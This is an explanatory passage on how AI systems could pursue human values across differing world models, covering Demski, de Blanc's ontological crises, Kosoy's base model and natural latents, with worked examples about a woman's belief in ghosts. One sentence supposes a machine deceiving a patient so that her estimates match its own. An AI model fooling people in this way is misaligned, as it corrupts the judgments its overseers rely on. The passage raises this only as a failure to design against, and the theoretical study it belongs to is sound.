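Demski points out that there may be no good translation, and he would want the machine to recognize this instead of using the best of several bad ones. He also sees no strong reason for people to want a translation.

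### Trusting a better judge

Demski's own proposal starts from the point of view of the person who needs help. He describes a psychiatrist who is also trained in philosophy and research psychology, and has won a Nobel prize for a theory of depression that led to better treatments. A patient could reasonably trust this psychiatrist to judge how depressed she is more accurately than she can herself, even if she could not follow the theory.

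Demski suggests that a machine should likewise pursue people's values using models that those people believe track the things they care about well. The patient must expect the machine's estimates to match her actual condition, not just her own estimates of it, because the machine could make the two sets of estimates match by fooling her.

Under this proposal, a patient doesn't have to choose between her own crude model and a translation she has no reason to accept. But since latent variables may not objectively exist, Demski lets people say what would count as a more accurate model of them. This causes trouble with ghosts, because if Agnes believes that a medium tracks the ghosts' moods better than anyone else, the machine should apparently rely on the medium.

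Demski could reply that Agnes also has more general standards, such as expecting experts to make successful predictions, and that the medium doesn't meet them. He allows that people's standards might lead a machine to discard a concept altogether. But then the answer depends on what Agnes would conclude after applying all her standards, and he designed his example so that she doesn't trust herself to do this.

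### Carrying a goal into a new model

An agent can face the same problem when it replaces its own model. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, defines an agent's "ontology" as the model it uses to predict and evaluate the results of its actions. When a new ontology leaves the agent's old goal without a clear meaning, the agent faces an ontological crisis, which it must resolve before it can plan.

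De Blanc's example is an agent that believes in classical physics and tries to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If it adopts quantum physics, it may no longer have a clear way to evaluate its goal, because its new model might not refer to atoms. The agent could avoid such crises by caring only about its observations, but De Blanc rejects this for the same reason Nadia did not want her robot to maximize the thermometer reading.

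He proposes a map, φ, from states of the new model to states of the old one. If φ matches a new state s to the old state t with probability φ(t | s), the score of s is:

U_new(s) = Σ φ(t | s) × U_old(t)

He chooses φ and a second map in the opposite direction so that each model can simulate the other as closely as possible, both in what each action leads to and in what the agent will observe.

De Blanc tested this on an agent that thinks it is in a corridor with four squares. The agent can move left or right, but can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or in between. It wants to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. The table shows the best map his program found in ten runs. The last column applies the same map to a different goal.

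| Square in the new model | Matching square in the old model | Score if the goal is the right end | Score if the goal is the old second square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with about equal probability | 0 | About 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The agent should still go to the right end, as expected. With the other goal, it would get about half the credit for standing in the new middle square, but its original goal doesn't determine whether that is what it wanted.

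De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and acknowledges that it would take too much computation for large models. It also looks for a match even when the old model is about things that do not exist, which is a problem. Suppose Agnes used to believe that the ghosts were either calm or restless, that restless ghosts made the floorboards creak, and that heating the house calmed them. She now believes that the timbers are either dry or damp, that damp timbers creak, and that heating dries them. If the probabilities are the same, the two models have the same structure. De Blanc's method ignores the labels, so it would match calm ghosts with dry timbers, and Agnes would come to care about dry timbers as she had cared about calm ghosts.

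### A base model with room for surprises

Kosoy reviewed *The Pointers Problem* and thought the problem it describes was very similar to de Blanc's. In de Blanc's version, one agent changes its model, while in Wentworth's, a person and a machine have different models. Kosoy answers both with the simple, fixed description that let Ruth revise her guesses about Paul without changing what she values.

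In her formal version, this description is a base model with a set of states and a reward, r, for each state. The base model allows a range of probabilities for how one state leads to another, instead of specifying one. Each hypothesis comes with a map, ι, from its own detailed states to the states of the base model. The map must be consistent with the starting state and the changes that the base model allows. The reward for a detailed state s is then r(ι(s)).

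Agnes's base model could have three states: her grandparents are at peace, they are troubled, or nobody is there.

| Hypothesis | Detailed state | Base state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| There are ghosts in the house | They sit quietly by the stove | At peace | 10 |
| There are ghosts in the house | They pace the attic | Troubled | 0 |
| There are no ghosts | The timbers are dry | Nobody there | 6 |
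| There are no ghosts | The timbers are damp | Nobody there | 6 |

With this map, the timbers no longer matter. Suppose Agnes's credence in ghosts is 0.5, and that if they exist, lighting a candle raises the chance that they are at peace from 0.4 to 0.8. Her expected utility is 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 6 = 7 if she lights the candle and 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 6 = 5 if she does not. If her credence falls to 0.01, the candle's advantage falls from 2 to 0.04, and she may decide that lighting it isn't worth the effort. This change in belief causes no crisis, because she already had a score for a world without ghosts.

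This shows that a value can make sense even if the person formed it with a false picture of the world. But the base model must be able to represent whatever the person later learns. If Agnes's base model had only the first two states, she would have to count the absence of ghosts as peace or as trouble. Demski's Agnes also does not know how to score a world without ghosts, or what would make honesty worthwhile in it. Kosoy's method needs those scores but cannot supply them.

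Kosoy also leaves open how much such an agent can be sure of learning when different hypotheses predict the same observations, as "no ghosts" and "ghosts that never make a sound" do. Kosoy thinks that a machine helping Agnes should use Agnes's initial credences as well as her utility function, so that its behaviour is rational from her point of view. Kosoy says the machine can still do better than Agnes, even though it starts from the same credences and utility function, because it can have other sources of information and other ways to act, including access to a computer that lets it consider a richer set of hypotheses.

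### When two models must share a concept

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when one agent can be certain that its latent variable has a counterpart in another agent's model. Their agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two observable things but may explain them differently. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* gives an example in which Alice thinks a series of numbers comes from rolls of a biased die, while Bob models the same numbers with a complicated neural network.

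A natural latent meets two conditions:

- **Mediation.** Once an agent knows the latent variable, neither observable gives any further information about the other.
- **Redundancy.** Either observable is enough on its own to determine the latent variable.

The temperature of a gas approximately meets both conditions. An observer can estimate it accurately from any moderately large part of the gas. Once the observer knows the temperature, the details of one part give almost no further information about the details of another part that is far enough away.

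Wentworth and Lorell assume that Bob's latent variable also satisfies mediation. They prove that Alice can then be certain that she can compute her variable from his, whatever his is, if and only if hers is a natural latent.

In Agnes's house, for example, the stairs and the attic always creak on the same nights. Agnes attributes this to restless ghosts, while a builder attributes it to something else. The builder's variable has to explain why the two places creak together. If it left open whether tonight was a creaking night, he could still learn something about the attic from hearing the stairs, so mediation would fail. His variable must therefore determine whether the house creaks, and so whether Agnes would call the ghosts restless.

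The proof in the other direction relies on the builder's freedom to choose his variable. His variable could be whether the stairs creak, which also satisfies mediation. If Agnes's variable included anything the stairs did not reveal, such as whether the ghosts were angry or sad, his model might have no counterpart for it. So the theorem guarantees a translation of the pattern of creaks but not of the ghosts' feelings, which are what Agnes cares about.

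So a concept can have a counterpart in another model without having a referent. Something can also be real without being a natural latent. For example, Thomas either felt fear or did not, but his feelings left no trace that two people could use to compare their models of him. The theorem is more helpful for concepts like "tree", which people can learn from many separate examples.

The conditions rarely hold exactly, but the theorem tolerates small errors. In one example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether most flips were heads, and does the same with another 1,000 flips. If every bias was equally likely at the start, the two batches usually have the same majority. After seeing one batch, she has on average 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the other's majority, compared with 1 bit for a single fair toss. The theorem implies that the coin's bias determines the majority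 to within about 0.12 bits. Most of the uncertainty comes from coins that are nearly fair.

Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that some sets of observables have no natural latent. Their agents must also agree on how to divide up what they observe and on what to expect from it. In a post accompanying the paper, also called *Natural Latents*, they announced a proof that whenever a looser kind of natural latent exists, one meeting the stricter conditions also exists, at least approximately. They then added an update saying that the proof had "a fatal flaw" and the question was still open.

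In *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025), Wentworth describes natural latents as a foothold that leaves much unexplained. The theory helps identify the information that models need to share, but it gives little guidance on how to represent it or on the laws that connect the resulting variables. A commenter objected that concepts such as love and humour may be natural only for minds built like human ones. If so, the theory may work better for gases than for much of what people value.

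*Condensation* introduces another theory of latent variables with similar goals, by Sam Eisenstat. Eisenstat also tries to show that, given some further assumptions, agents who agree about a few observable things will share more abstract concepts.

### Whether one's own values have a referent

Agnes may also be unsure what she values. Wentworth thinks people have beliefs about their own values and revise them in response to evidence, as when someone says she thought she wanted something but was disappointed when she got it. On his view, feelings of pleasure or displeasure are evidence about people's values, but people can discount a feeling that has another explanation. In his example, someone might attribute their disgust at eating ant larvae to a built-in aversion to insects.

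Suppose Agnes stops believing in ghosts but still feels guilty whenever she forgets the candle. She thinks there is a 0.5 chance that she values remembering her grandparents for its own sake, and an independent 0.5 chance that her upbringing makes her feel guilty regardless. If either would cause the guilt and nothing else would, feeling guilty raises the probability that she values remembrance to 0.5 / 0.75, or about 0.67. Her sister then reminds her how their mother used to scold them for forgetting the candle. If this makes Agnes certain that her upbringing makes her feel guilty regardless, the probability that she values remembrance falls back to 0.5.

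Critics doubt that Agnes has anything to be right or wrong about here. Someone who tries a new food and dislikes it has learned about the food, and a teenager who gives up an ideal has changed her values rather than discovered what they already were. *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* offers a partial answer. It describes a computer-generated video of an imaginary object called a squirgle. The squirgle exists only in the video, but viewers can still notice a scratch on it and predict that a shiny spot will be there later. A person's values might similarly be a consistent pattern in her feelings, with nothing behind it.

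But if half of the screen turns blue, one viewer may think the television is faulty and another that the squirgle has turned blue, and no real squirgle exists to settle the matter. Similarly, Agnes could regard her guilt as interference from her upbringing, while her sister regards it as part of what Agnes values. Wentworth replies that some uncertainty about a latent variable is normal even with all the evidence. In a standard model of a gas, for example, even the exact velocities of all the molecules leave a little uncertainty about the temperature.

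That uncertainty would be only a few parts in a trillion for a litre of air, whereas the sisters disagree about whether Agnes values remembrance at all. More evidence might bring them closer to agreement. If the guilt outlasted all of Agnes's other childhood habits, and she was glad when her own children lit a candle without being asked, her upbringing would be a less convincing explanation.
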